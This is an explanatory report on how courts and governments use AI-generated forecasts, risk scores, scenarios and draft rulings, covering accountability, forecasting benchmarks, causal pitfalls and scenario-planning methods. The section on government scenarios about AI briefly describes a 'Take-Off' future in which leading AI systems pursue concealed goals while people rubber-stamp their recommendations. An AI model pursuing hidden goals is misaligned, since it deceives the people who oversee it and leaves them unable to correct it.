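# AI-generated scenarios in courts and government: how they are used, how they sway judgement, and who answers for the decision

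## What AI-generated scenarios are and what it means to answer for a decision

Judges and public officials often have to base decisions on what they expect to happen. A judge who grants bail has to consider whether the defendant will return to court, and a minister who raises a tax has to consider how it will change what people buy. They have long relied on probation officers, economists and legal advisers for help. Some of that help now comes from artificial intelligence (AI). Surveys find that some judges use it, as do some foresight staff, the officials who study several possible futures so that colleagues can test a policy before adopting it.

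An AI-generated scenario is a description, produced wholly or largely by an AI system, of how a situation could unfold or could have unfolded. How a decision-maker can safely use one depends on its kind, especially on whether anyone can ever find out that it was wrong.

### Four kinds of output

- A forecast is a stated probability or value for something that people can later check. Example: a 30 per cent chance that the backlog of criminal cases will pass 80,000 by December.
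- A risk score is a forecast about one person, reduced to a number or a category. Example: "high risk" of missing a court date.
- A written scenario is an account of how events could go. Example: two pages on what happens to a port town in the three years after the government closes its ferry route.
- A case analysis sets out the facts, the law and the arguments in a dispute, and a draft ruling adds a proposed decision with reasons. Example: a memo on whether a landlord's notice was valid, with an order ready for the judge to sign.

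Risk scores usually come from a statistical formula. Its builders search the records of past defendants for facts that were associated with missed hearings or new offences, and give each fact a weight. A clerk then enters the same facts about a new defendant to get a score. Sir Robert Buckland's *AI, Judges and Judgement*, which draws on his time as a part-time judge in England, gives the familiar example of COMPAS, a tool American courts use to inform decisions on bail, sentencing and parole.

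A large language model (LLM) writes the prose. An LLM is an AI system that is trained on text and produces answers, summaries and drafts on request. Buckland contrasts systems that sort things into categories, such as email spam filters, with generative systems, which produce new material resembling the data they learned from. An LLM is a generative system that can write the port-town scenario or the landlord memo, and it will also forecast a probability if an official asks for one.

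People build a simulation by writing rules for how a system behaves and setting the starting conditions, then have a computer run the system forward. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, James Ancell, a head of foresight in the UK Cabinet Office, says his team has explored "digital twins", virtual replicas of real-world systems on which officials can try a change before making it. The resulting numbers are a forecast if somebody vouches that they show what will happen, and material for a scenario if they show only what follows from a set of assumptions.

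Forecasts are the easiest of the four kinds to score, though seldom one at a time. A forecast that gave an event a 30 per cent chance is not wrong just because the event happens. People can check a set of forecasts for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About thirty of every hundred events that a system put at 30 per cent should happen.

Risk scores allow the same check, but the outcome data are incomplete. When a judge keeps a "high risk" defendant in custody, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up for court, so the recorded outcomes come mainly from people whom judges released. Outsiders can still test the scores. Buckland recounts an investigation in which the news organisation ProPublica concluded that, among defendants who did not reoffend, white defendants were half as likely as defendants of colour to have been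 labelled high risk by COMPAS. People dispute whether such a gap makes a score unfair, but nobody could have measured the gap if COMPAS had produced only prose.

A written scenario describes what could happen, so what actually happens does not make it right or wrong. Readers can still fault it for starting from a false premise, including a step that does not follow, or leaving out an obvious possibility.

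Some parts of a case analysis are easier to check than others. A reader can check the citations and quotations on the same day, because a precedent either exists or does not. False content that an LLM presents as fact, such as a case that no court ever decided, is called a hallucination. Hallucinations have appeared in signed rulings, including an order from a federal court in Mississippi. The conclusion of an analysis is harder to score. An appeal court may reverse a judge who followed it, which settles the case but does not measure an error the way a missed court date does. The analysis contains a forecast that anyone can score only where it predicts how a court will rule.

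### Scenarios that people write about AI

Government documents also use "scenario" for possible futures of AI, as distinct from scenarios generated by AI. The best British example is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures meant to help officials plan. In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and disrupts less than people expected. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but freely available systems and their misuse spread widely. In Augmented Growth, progress continues and people are still involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, people are pushed out of most tasks. In Take-Off, the leading systems surpass human experts and pursue concealed goals.

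The method matters here because an LLM can now imitate this sort of work in a minute. For the first edition, in 2023, the office consulted more than 70 experts and settled on five major uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the team added a sixth uncertainty, job losses to AI, rewrote the evidence, and put the new narratives through workshops and peer review.

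The office calls the results "not predictions" and says their likelihood is outside the scope of the work. It also expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios. Nobody will therefore be able to say in 2030 that Slow Burn was mistaken, even though anyone will be able to check whether its market correction happened in 2028. The document also makes some claims that sound like forecasts, such as "AI capabilities will continue to increase", but the office asks readers not to take these as predictions either. An official who quotes from such a document should check whether she is quoting a scenario or one of these more general claims.

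### What accountability means

People often call an official accountable simply to praise her. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens likened the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

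Under this definition, the actor may be a person or an organisation, but the forum must be a specific person or body, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Publishing data for everyone is transparency, which Bovens treats as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since no specific body has to look at the data. Consulting the public beforehand is not accountability either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Bovens writes of "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still secure redress. The consequences need only be possible. They range from fines and resignations to bad publicity, and include the forum's power to block or amend the decision.

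That last item matters for judges. In countries with the rule of law, Buckland writes, judges are independent of the government and of one another, and their decisions are "theirs and theirs alone". A parliament does not normally summon a judge to defend a sentence. Instead, the judge gives reasons, which a higher court can read and find inadequate. This seems to meet Bovens's definition, but only weakly, because the judge takes no part in the argument on appeal and the consequence falls on the ruling, not the judge.

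An AI system cannot take the actor's place. An LLM will produce an explanation of its output when asked, but it has no obligation to anyone and faces no consequences if the explanation is bad.

Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame, given what she knew and could have done. It needs no forum, so an analyst who pastes an unchecked AI paragraph into a briefing is at fault even if nobody asks her about it. Legal liability concerns whether a court can punish someone or make them pay under a legal rule. An institution can be accountable without being liable. When Bovens wrote, the UK, France and the Netherlands accepted that local public bodies could commit crimes but exempted the organs of the state. A ministry there might therefore have had to explain a failure to parliament even though no prosecutor could charge it.

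### The people behind one decision

Several people usually contribute to a decision that one person signs. The developer builds the AI system and knows roughly how often it errs, but knows nothing about the case. The supplier, sometimes the same company, sells it to the court or ministry and writes the instructions for use. A clerk or analyst types the question, sees the raw output and chooses what to pass on. The judge or minister signs, often after reading only a tidy memo. Afterwards, an appeal court, a parliamentary committee or an auditor may review the decision, using whatever records survive. In "Self-Service", one of the futures that Ancell sketches, ministers query analytical systems directly, with no analyst in between.

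Bovens calls the resulting difficulty the problem of many hands: outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what. He lists four ways for a forum to cope:

1. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account.
2. It can start with the person at the top, who answers for everyone below.
3. It can pick any member to answer for the whole body, which he thinks suits only special cases such as a small cabinet.
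4. It can judge each person by his or her own contribution.

He considers individual judgement the most morally adequate. It is also the most demanding, because the forum has to establish what each person did.

One British case involved most of these in under a year. On 16 October 2025 a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend their team's football match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, citing disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam the year before. Some of the police's claims about Amsterdam came from a query to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. A police letter of 10 October, six days before the decision, contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026),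 the report of an inquiry by members of parliament. A police paper for a further meeting on 24 October also cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that Copilot had invented. That match cannot have caused the ban, which was already eight days old.

The Home Affairs Committee held that responsibility for the decision ultimately rested with the council, which issues the safety certificate for the ground. It also faulted the advisory group for failing to challenge the police. It criticised the chief constable, Craig Guildford, most sharply. He had told the MPs on 6 January 2026 that his force did not use AI. The committee found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had told him of it, but it said his failure to find out showed "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a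 letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, reported that some of the material in the paper of 24 October had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing it. Birmingham City Council described the police as the "key drivers" of the ban but accepted that it had work of its own to do.

Guildford, the police chief, was the first to face consequences. He retired after the Home Secretary said that she had lost confidence in him. In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three other officers and a member of staff. The Jewish Chronicle reported in *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for ‘gross misconduct’* that the staff member had allegedly used AI to obtain the false information. At that point the IOPC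 had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer. A critic could also hold Microsoft responsible, since its product generated the match.

Cooke attributed the failure to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, rather than to excessive faith in a machine. In his account, the police expected trouble from the Maccabi fans and overstated the evidence for it. Research on AI advice more often concerns two other errors, anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring is the pull of a first number or proposal on a later judgement, even when it carries little information. If a judge reads a proposed sentence of eight years before forming her own view, it may move her decision closer to eight. Automation bias, commonly called over-trust, means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to a different answer. For example, a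 clerk might leave a precedent in an AI-generated draft even though the court's own database has no such case.

An override is a human decision that departs from the AI recommendation. Overrides become rarer in two of the Government Office for Science's future scenarios. In Transformation Economy, people "override AI less and less", and in Take-Off, they nearly always rubber-stamp recommendations that they struggle to understand. These scenarios are imagined, so they are not evidence of what judges and officials do today. An override is also not good in itself, because a judge who releases a "high risk" defendant may know something that the formula left out or may just be wrong.

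## Deciding whether a question suits an AI forecast

An official can now get a forecast from an AI system in a few minutes for a few dollars. Before she asks, she should work out whether anyone will be able to check the answer, whether the system has a track record on questions of that type, and whether the question involves a hidden value judgement that she should make herself.

### What to settle before asking

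People can check an answer later if the question includes an event or a quantity, a date, and a source that will settle it. For example, "Will the ministry's published count of outstanding criminal cases exceed 80,000 on 31 December?" includes all three. A question such as "Will the courts be under pressure next year?" is missing both a specific event and a source.

Even a carefully worded question cannot be settled if nobody collects the data. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking a system built by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The answer, 7 per cent, took five minutes and cost $8. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8 per cent, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how she read the question. But according to FutureSearch's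 explanation, the United States does not routinely count colds, so nobody may be able to tell in 2040 whether the rate has halved. The agreement between the two systems is also weaker evidence than it looks, because different AI systems can make the same mistake.

An AI system's forecasting record is useful only for judging how well it will forecast similar questions. A system that has forecast hundreds of monthly inflation figures well has given little evidence that it can predict whether a coalition government will survive a scandal. The record also applies only to that system, so a department that uses a general office assistant cannot rely on the scores of a specialised forecasting system, even if both contain similar LLMs.

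Value choices are easiest to spot in questions that use "should" or "worth". Answering "Is closing the ferry route worth it?" requires several forecasts, such as how much money the closure will save and how many residents will lose their jobs, and a decision about how many lost jobs a given saving would justify. The official can ask the AI system for the forecasts and leave that decision to the minister. Words such as "success" and "best" also involve value choices that need to be separated from the forecasts, because the system has to adopt some definition of them to answer, and the official may not notice which.

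### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures the error in a stated probability. It is the squared difference between the forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a system gives a probability of 0.8 that the backlog will pass 80,000, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the backlog does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a system's overall score is its average over many questions. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

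The squaring rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. If the true chance is 0.8, a system that states 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on average. A system that exaggerates to 1 scores 0 when the event happens and 1 when it does not, which averages 0.20. A system that understates the chance as 0.6 also averages 0.20. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Stating q = p removes the second term, but the first depends only on the event.

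A Brier score, where lower is better, means little without the questions behind it. A forecaster who always gives the correct probability averages 0.25 on events as uncertain as a coin toss and about 0.01 on events with a 99 per cent chance. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about hit rates, noting that a forecaster who is always right about whether the sun will rise has shown no skill. A supplier that advertises a low score should therefore say who else answered the same questions and how they did.

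A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose 30 out of 100 trials overrun. A system that gives every trial a 30 per cent chance of overrunning is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the clerk who has to allocate courtrooms, because every trial gets the same forecast. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. A better system gives 50 of the trials a 10 per cent chance and the other 50 a 50 per cent chance, and 5 and 25 of them overrun. It is just as well calibrated, but the clerk can use its forecasts to see which trials are more likely to overrun, and its Brier score is 0.17.

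### How well LLMs forecast in late 2026

The main comparison with human experts is ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from data series such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The human standard comes from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 they were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best LLM, GPT-4.5, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger.

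By July 2026 the gap between the top AI systems and superforecasters had become too small to detect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put a system from the company Cassi AI at the top, with a p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41 per cent of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

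A test that finds no difference does not prove that there is none. The institute also has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions, because it last collected their predictions in 2024. It acknowledged that this estimate grows less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but its description of the 2024 exercise is still relevant.

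Every season, the forecasting site Metaculus collects new forecasts from a team of ten professionals, its "Pros", and compares them with those of a team of the ten best bots. The bots' score is zero when the teams do equally well and negative when the Pros do better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported −0.26 for the summer, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best, so the leading bots' results are a poor guide to how well an average bot forecasts.

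On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. One season of the Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who comes first. Earlier that summer, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning, which earns a poor Brier score of 0.72.

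The leading systems use LLMs as part of a longer process. Cassi's, for example, breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models and has another LLM check the reasoning before producing a final number. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialised systems.

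Experts disagree about where AI forecasting is still weak. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters think that AI does well on data-rich questions, such as those about weather, sport and finance, and badly on geopolitical questions where data are sparse. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter essay by a forecaster who works with Preseen, gives less weight to human judgement. It argues that people often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long, while an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. In one case, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The essay also acknowledges that such systems are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability. Neither side has much evidence about events decades away, because there has not been time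 to score LLMs on them.

### Forecasting the results of trials

Most of these questions are about what will happen in the world at large, while a ministry more often wants to know how much a programme will change something, which economists call its treatment effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked LLMs to predict treatment effects from pre-registrations, the public descriptions of planned trials that economists often file before they have results. Vivalt then compared the predictions with the papers that later appeared.

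She started from 39 papers whose results first became public in 2026. Claude Opus 5 drafted questions from the pre-registrations and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Neither had been given the results. This produced 14,103 questions, but most did not match a single published number. After further checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. Each model answered only questions from papers released after its knowledge cutoff, the date its developer says its knowledge ends, and none could search the web.

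The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was tested on 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its mean error 0.098. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ on an outcome, so if exam marks have a standard deviation of ten, the median error is about half a mark. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 and a mean of 0.122. Astra's mean squared error, which works like the Brier score but for quantities, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that simple method and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. On these questions, an official who used Astra's forecasts instead of assuming that programmes have no effect would have cut the squared error by almost half.

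The models' uncertainty estimates were also useful. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the published result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 74.7 and 82.9 per cent of the time, but for the oldest, GPT-5.1, it did so only 65.3 per cent of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so an official who receives a wide range has some reason to run a pilot before funding the programme.

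The study did not ask human forecasters the same questions, so it does not show whether an LLM would beat a department's own economists. The sample also favours trials with detailed descriptions. Forecasts were generally better when descriptions were longer, so an official who supplies two lines about a policy idea can expect larger errors than Vivalt found.

The study also shows that ranking forecasts can involve value choices. Vivalt ranked the effects first by the average forecast and then by an optimistic forecast, which the result had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. Switching from one to the other replaced between 21.2 and 39.6 per cent of the top tenth. Part of that change may come from noise in small trials. The rest depends on how much a minister values a small chance of a large benefit, which can't be determined from an accuracy score. Both rankings also treat a gain of one standard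 deviation as equally valuable for every outcome, whether school attendance or income.

### Leaked answers, copied prices and yes/no questions

Researchers often test LLMs on questions that have already been resolved, so that they don't have to wait for the answers. But the answer may be in a model's training data or in a search result, and the model may then appear to forecast an outcome when it is only repeating it. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid the training-data problem by using questions about events that have not yet happened, which is why Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, regards ForecastBench as free of this contamination.

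Leaks are a bigger risk in Vivalt's study, because the results were public when the models answered. She searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, and asked the models to report any results they recalled. They recalled none from the 39 papers, though they recalled some from papers she had already excluded. She then removed the papers the models had forecast most accurately, where leaks would be most likely, up to about half the sample. Every model still beat the average of the remaining papers. A large leak is therefore unlikely to explain the models' accuracy, though she accepts that she cannot rule out leaks completely.

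The complaint about copying applies to ForecastBench's market questions, where the prompt includes a recent market price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. A system can score well by copying the price, without any insight of its own. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices the forecasters were shown. It found that 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, some of which would succeed by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested alone.

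Dominus also reports that ForecastBench's own basic models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where higher is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 50. Simply repeating the price would have scored 70.93.

In the benchmark's defence, the superforecasters saw prices too, and the Forecasting Research Institute had itself reported the advantage that prices give. Data-series questions also have no betting price to copy, and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table of those questions in July. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots in its tournaments, although a bot that searches the web may find a price elsewhere. Vivalt's models had only the trial descriptions and could not search. If an active market already covers an official's question, she should look at the price first and then ask what the AI forecast adds. If there is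 no market, she should give less weight to scores that a system earned when it could see market prices.

A budget requires an amount, but ForecastBench's questions have so far been about the probability of yes/no events. The institute planned to add questions about ranges of values in autumn 2026. Metaculus already includes numeric questions. In spring 2026, its bots did slightly better than the Pros on 21 of these, with a score of 3.47, and worse on 63 yes/no questions, with a score of −2.51. They did worst on the nine multiple-choice questions, but Metaculus warns against reading much into such small groups. Vivalt's larger sample of numerical forecasts is better evidence that LLMs can forecast amounts, at least where a detailed trial plan defines what the amount means.

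### "What will happen if we adopt this policy?"

AI systems have a weaker record on conditional forecasts, which answer questions that begin with "if". Astral Codex Ten, after talking to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested such questions about a year earlier and that the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The researchers, who were preparing a new test, expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

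Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead an official, because it gives the probability of an event if a policy is adopted, not the policy's effect on that event. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an election in which voters might turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and the economy might then stay bad. A correct forecast would link a Democratic victory with a weak economy even if the victory did nothing to cause it.

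The same thing can happen with a court backlog. Imagine 100 years in which a ministry decides whether to open extra courtrooms. Arrests surge in half of those years, and the ministry usually opens courtrooms when it sees a surge. The table gives the number of years in which the backlog passes 80,000.

| | Extra courtrooms | No extra courtrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Surge in arrests | 24 of 40 years (60%) | 8 of 10 years (80%) |
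| No surge | 1 of 10 years (10%) | 12 of 40 years (30%) |
| All years | 25 of 50 years (50%) | 20 of 50 years (40%) |

In this history, opening extra courtrooms lowers the chance of passing 80,000 by 20 percentage points, both in years with a surge and in years without one. But most of the years with extra courtrooms are also years with a surge, which makes the bottom row misleading. A system that has learned this history will correctly forecast a 50 per cent chance of passing 80,000 in years when the ministry opens courtrooms and a 40 per cent chance in years when it does not. A minister could wrongly conclude from those two figures that courtrooms make things worse.

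To estimate the effect, the analyst has to compare the two policies over the same mix of years. Half the years have a surge, so if courtrooms were opened every year, the chance of a backlog would be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. If they were never opened, it would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. Opening courtrooms therefore lowers the chance of a backlog by 20 percentage points. Statisticians write the chance of a backlog in years when courtrooms were opened as P(backlog | courtrooms). They write the chance if someone opened them regardless of what would normally have led to it as P(backlog | do(courtrooms)).

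This correction works only if the analyst knows about the surge and nothing else affects both the ministry's choice and the backlog. An AI system could allow for many more such causes than a person could. Ten yes/no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which Astral Codex Ten notes would be absurd to put to human forecasters but practical to put to a machine. At least one company tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. Adding factors can also make the estimate worse. If the analyst holds constant the number of trials completed, for example, she hides the benefit of extra courtrooms, which reduce the backlog by allowing more trials.

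The wording of the question can bring the problem back. If an official asks what will happen "if the ministry opens emergency courtrooms", the system may reasonably infer that the ministry expects trouble. She can reduce that risk by describing current conditions, asking for one forecast with the courtrooms and one without, and telling the system to hold all other current conditions fixed. This does not guarantee a causal answer, but it lets her check whether the explanation for one forecast assumes a surge that is missing from the other.

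Checking the answer is harder still, because the ministry can take only one of the two courses and nobody sees what the other would have produced. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get round this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. Randomised trials offer a similar comparison in real life, since chance decides who receives the programme. Of Vivalt's 39 candidate papers, 37 used some form of randomisation, so her results are encouraging evidence about causal forecasts for programmes tested under trial conditions. But a national reform that applies to everyone at once leaves no untreated group for comparison, and it may change prices or behaviour in ways that a small trial would not.

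### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast about another country's inflation will rarely affect that inflation, but a forecast that reaches the people who control the outcome may well affect it. Suppose a system gives the court backlog an 80 per cent chance of passing 80,000 cases, the ministry opens courtrooms in response, and the backlog stays below that number. This self-defeating forecast has a Brier score of 0.64, although it was useful and may have been accurate when the ministry received it.

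Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. A published forecast that half the shops in a port town will close may lead banks to refuse loans to the shopkeepers, and shops that would have survived may then close. The forecast then scores well partly because it helped put shops out of business. An official who sees only the score would take it as evidence that the system modelled the town well.

Sometimes no forecast can be correct, because the response to it changes the chance of the event. In a year with a surge in arrests, the chance of passing 80,000 might be 80 per cent without extra courtrooms and 60 per cent with them. If the ministry opens courtrooms only when the forecast is above 70 per cent, any forecast above that level lowers the chance to 60 per cent, and any other forecast leaves it at 80 per cent. If the ministry instead increased the number of courtrooms gradually as the forecast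 rose, some figure between 60 and 80 per cent would still be correct after the ministry had reacted to it.

If a forecast could change what officials do, they can ask for a separate one for each course of action. A forecast of 80 per cent if the ministry does nothing and 60 per cent if it opens the courtrooms still applies whichever it chooses. Only the forecast for the chosen course can be scored, so the scorer needs to know which course the ministry took.

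## Producing scenarios for a policy decision

A forecast for each course of action covers only the events a ministry thought to ask about, and officials write scenarios partly to find the events they missed. An official planning to close a ferry route might get a good estimate of the job losses but never ask what happens if the town's only doctor leaves. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) gives a second reason to write scenarios: a prediction presents one fixed future, and policymakers who accept it may overlook their power to change it.

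The method became well known through the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. Its planners wrote scenarios ranging from oil producers restricting supply to continued growth with no crisis. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's leaders had already worked through a similar disruption. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) retells this history and sets out the usual standards for a scenario. It should be plausible, meaning it could happen even if it is unlikely. It should also be consistent with itself, relevant to the decision and challenging to what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set should differ in structure rather than be variations on one story.

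### The procedure, step by step

Staff scan for signs of change, choose the driving forces, build contrasting futures, write them out, and test the policy against each one. For example, a transport ministry might do this when it wants to end a subsidised ferry between a port town and a city across the bay.

In the scan, staff collect anything that hints at a relevant change, such as company accounts, planning applications, school enrolments or research on cheaper boats. An LLM can extract the relevant claims from thousands of pages and group the duplicates. Staff decide which documents to include and check a sample of the claims against the originals. They also have to talk to people, because workers at the town's fish plant may know that the owner wants to sell long before anyone writes it down.

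A driving force, or driver, is a factor whose value distinguishes one future from another. An LLM can propose thirty drivers in a minute, but staff should choose among them, because the choice determines which futures the minister sees. Workshop participants often pick the two drivers they consider most uncertain. Here those might be whether the fish plant stays open and whether a private company starts its own boat service. Closing the public ferry is the policy being tested, so it should not be a driver.

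Two drivers with two values each give four futures:

| | A private boat starts | No private boat |
|---|---|---|
| Fish plant stays open | The plant ships its catch by private boat, and residents pay higher fares | The plant sends its catch by the coast road and loses orders when storms block it |
| Fish plant closes | Workers find jobs in the city and commute by private boat | Workers cannot commute, and families with children move away |

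Adding drivers soon produces too many combinations, like the 32 that the Government Office for Science had to sort through. An LLM can list the combinations and flag those that look contradictory. Staff should still read the flagged ones, since a future can look contradictory just because it is unfamiliar.

Each remaining future then needs a story of the events that lead to it from the present. LLMs save the most effort at this step, but Abdelwahed and colleagues warn that LLM narratives read smoothly and are often inconsistent. For example, an LLM might write that the ministry sells the ferry terminal for housing in the first year and that a private boat docks there in the second.

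Such contradictions are easy to miss. In a simplified version of the Shell exercise, Abdelwahed and colleagues describe a group of oil producers that imposes an embargo and later splits up while the embargo stays in force. Each event is possible when it happens, because the producers are united both when they impose the embargo and just before they split. But the producers must stay united for as long as the embargo lasts. Anyone reviewing a scenario therefore has to check at every step whether the conditions for earlier events still hold.

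Finally, staff test the same policy against all four futures. Ending the ferry saves the subsidy in each of them and does the most harm where the plant closes and no private boat starts. The ministry could keep the terminal in public ownership for three years to make it easier for a private company to step in. An LLM can draft the objections that the plant, the commuters and the finance ministry might raise. Staff have to check whether those objections are realistic, and the minister has to decide how much harm to the town the saving would justify. She would need a forecast, not a scenario, to know how likely the worst future is.

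### The Australian pilot

An Australian state government has tried using LLMs for much of this procedure. *Human–Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, by Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, describes the pilot as a design science project, in which a team builds a tool, tries it on a real task and revises it in rounds. The researchers judged that the LLMs improved scenario generation, made document processing more efficient and supported human decisions. They also found that experts had to validate the output and oversee the process, so the government could not fully automate the work.

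According to *Outsmarting uncertainty*, Queensland University of Technology's summary of the research, the pilot cut staff hours by 60 to 70 per cent and the cost of producing scenarios by about 60 per cent. The team reportedly analysed thousands of pages of policy documents in weeks instead of months, using software that recognised passages with the same meaning and reduced manual extraction by 95.2 per cent. The pilot produced eight scenarios instead of the traditional four.

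These figures come from the researchers, and any saving depends on what they compared the pilot with. QUT says ordinary scenario planning often takes 12 to 18 months or requires expensive consultants. A department that normally holds two workshops with its own staff would save much less. Eight scenarios are better than four only if the extra ones show the minister something new and she has time to read them.

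QUT recommends that experts check and correct some outputs directly, but for high-volume tasks oversee the process without reading everything. Extracting information from thousands of pages has to rely mostly on process oversight, so an error there may carry over into a scenario, even one that an expert later reads carefully. QUT also advises teams to make every AI-generated insight traceable to a source document, and to use even hallucinations as a source of unusual ideas. A team can do both if it separates statements about the present, which need a source, from invented future events.

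### Seven prompts at the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published a much faster method. In its *Instant Scenarios*, two staff members describe preparing for meetings about a communications strategy and a research programme when they had only minutes to do work that normally takes weeks.

They spent about half their time preparing without AI. They defined the purpose and made three lists: their own organisation's aims and activities, the people and bodies it deals with, and outside factors such as elections and cybersecurity. Keeping the lists separate let them test how they would act under conditions they had not chosen.

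Their method then uses seven prompts, and the user corrects each answer before going on:

1. Read the three lists.
2. List the organisation's most important objectives.
3. List changes among the bodies it deals with that could disrupt those objectives.
4. List surprising political, economic, technological, social or environmental changes that could do the same.
5. Combine these into four contrasting stories, each with a catchy name.
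6. Write two questions that each story raises for today's strategy.
7. Put the stories, opportunities, threats and questions in a table.

The second prompt needs the closest attention. If the LLM lists "reduce spending" as an objective and leaves out "keep the town connected", every later answer will treat the ferry mainly as a cost. Staff can avoid this by writing the objectives themselves.

The OECD paper says that "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you". It judges that the results may be adequate for informal discussion among critical colleagues, but are unfit for official publication without a thorough review. It also recommends disclosing the use of AI and checking for bias. The paper describes the exercise as useful but does not compare its scenarios with ones written by people, so it offers evidence of speed and convenience rather than quality. It also suggests that a team loses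 something when it receives finished scenarios instead of writing them together.

### What practitioners report

The largest survey of this work is the World Economic Forum and OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), which covered 167 foresight experts from 55 countries in mid-2025. Two-thirds used AI in their work. Of those users, 69 per cent used it to analyse or group trends, 63 per cent to develop scenarios and 60 per cent to scan for emerging issues. Most respondents still used it for simpler research tasks, and very few had built it into the whole foresight process.

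Users most often named saved time as the main benefit (39 per cent), while only 10 per cent named better scenario development. At the simplest level of use, the reported gain in speed was about 10 to 15 per cent, far below the Australian figures. The pilot changed the whole process, which may explain part of the difference.

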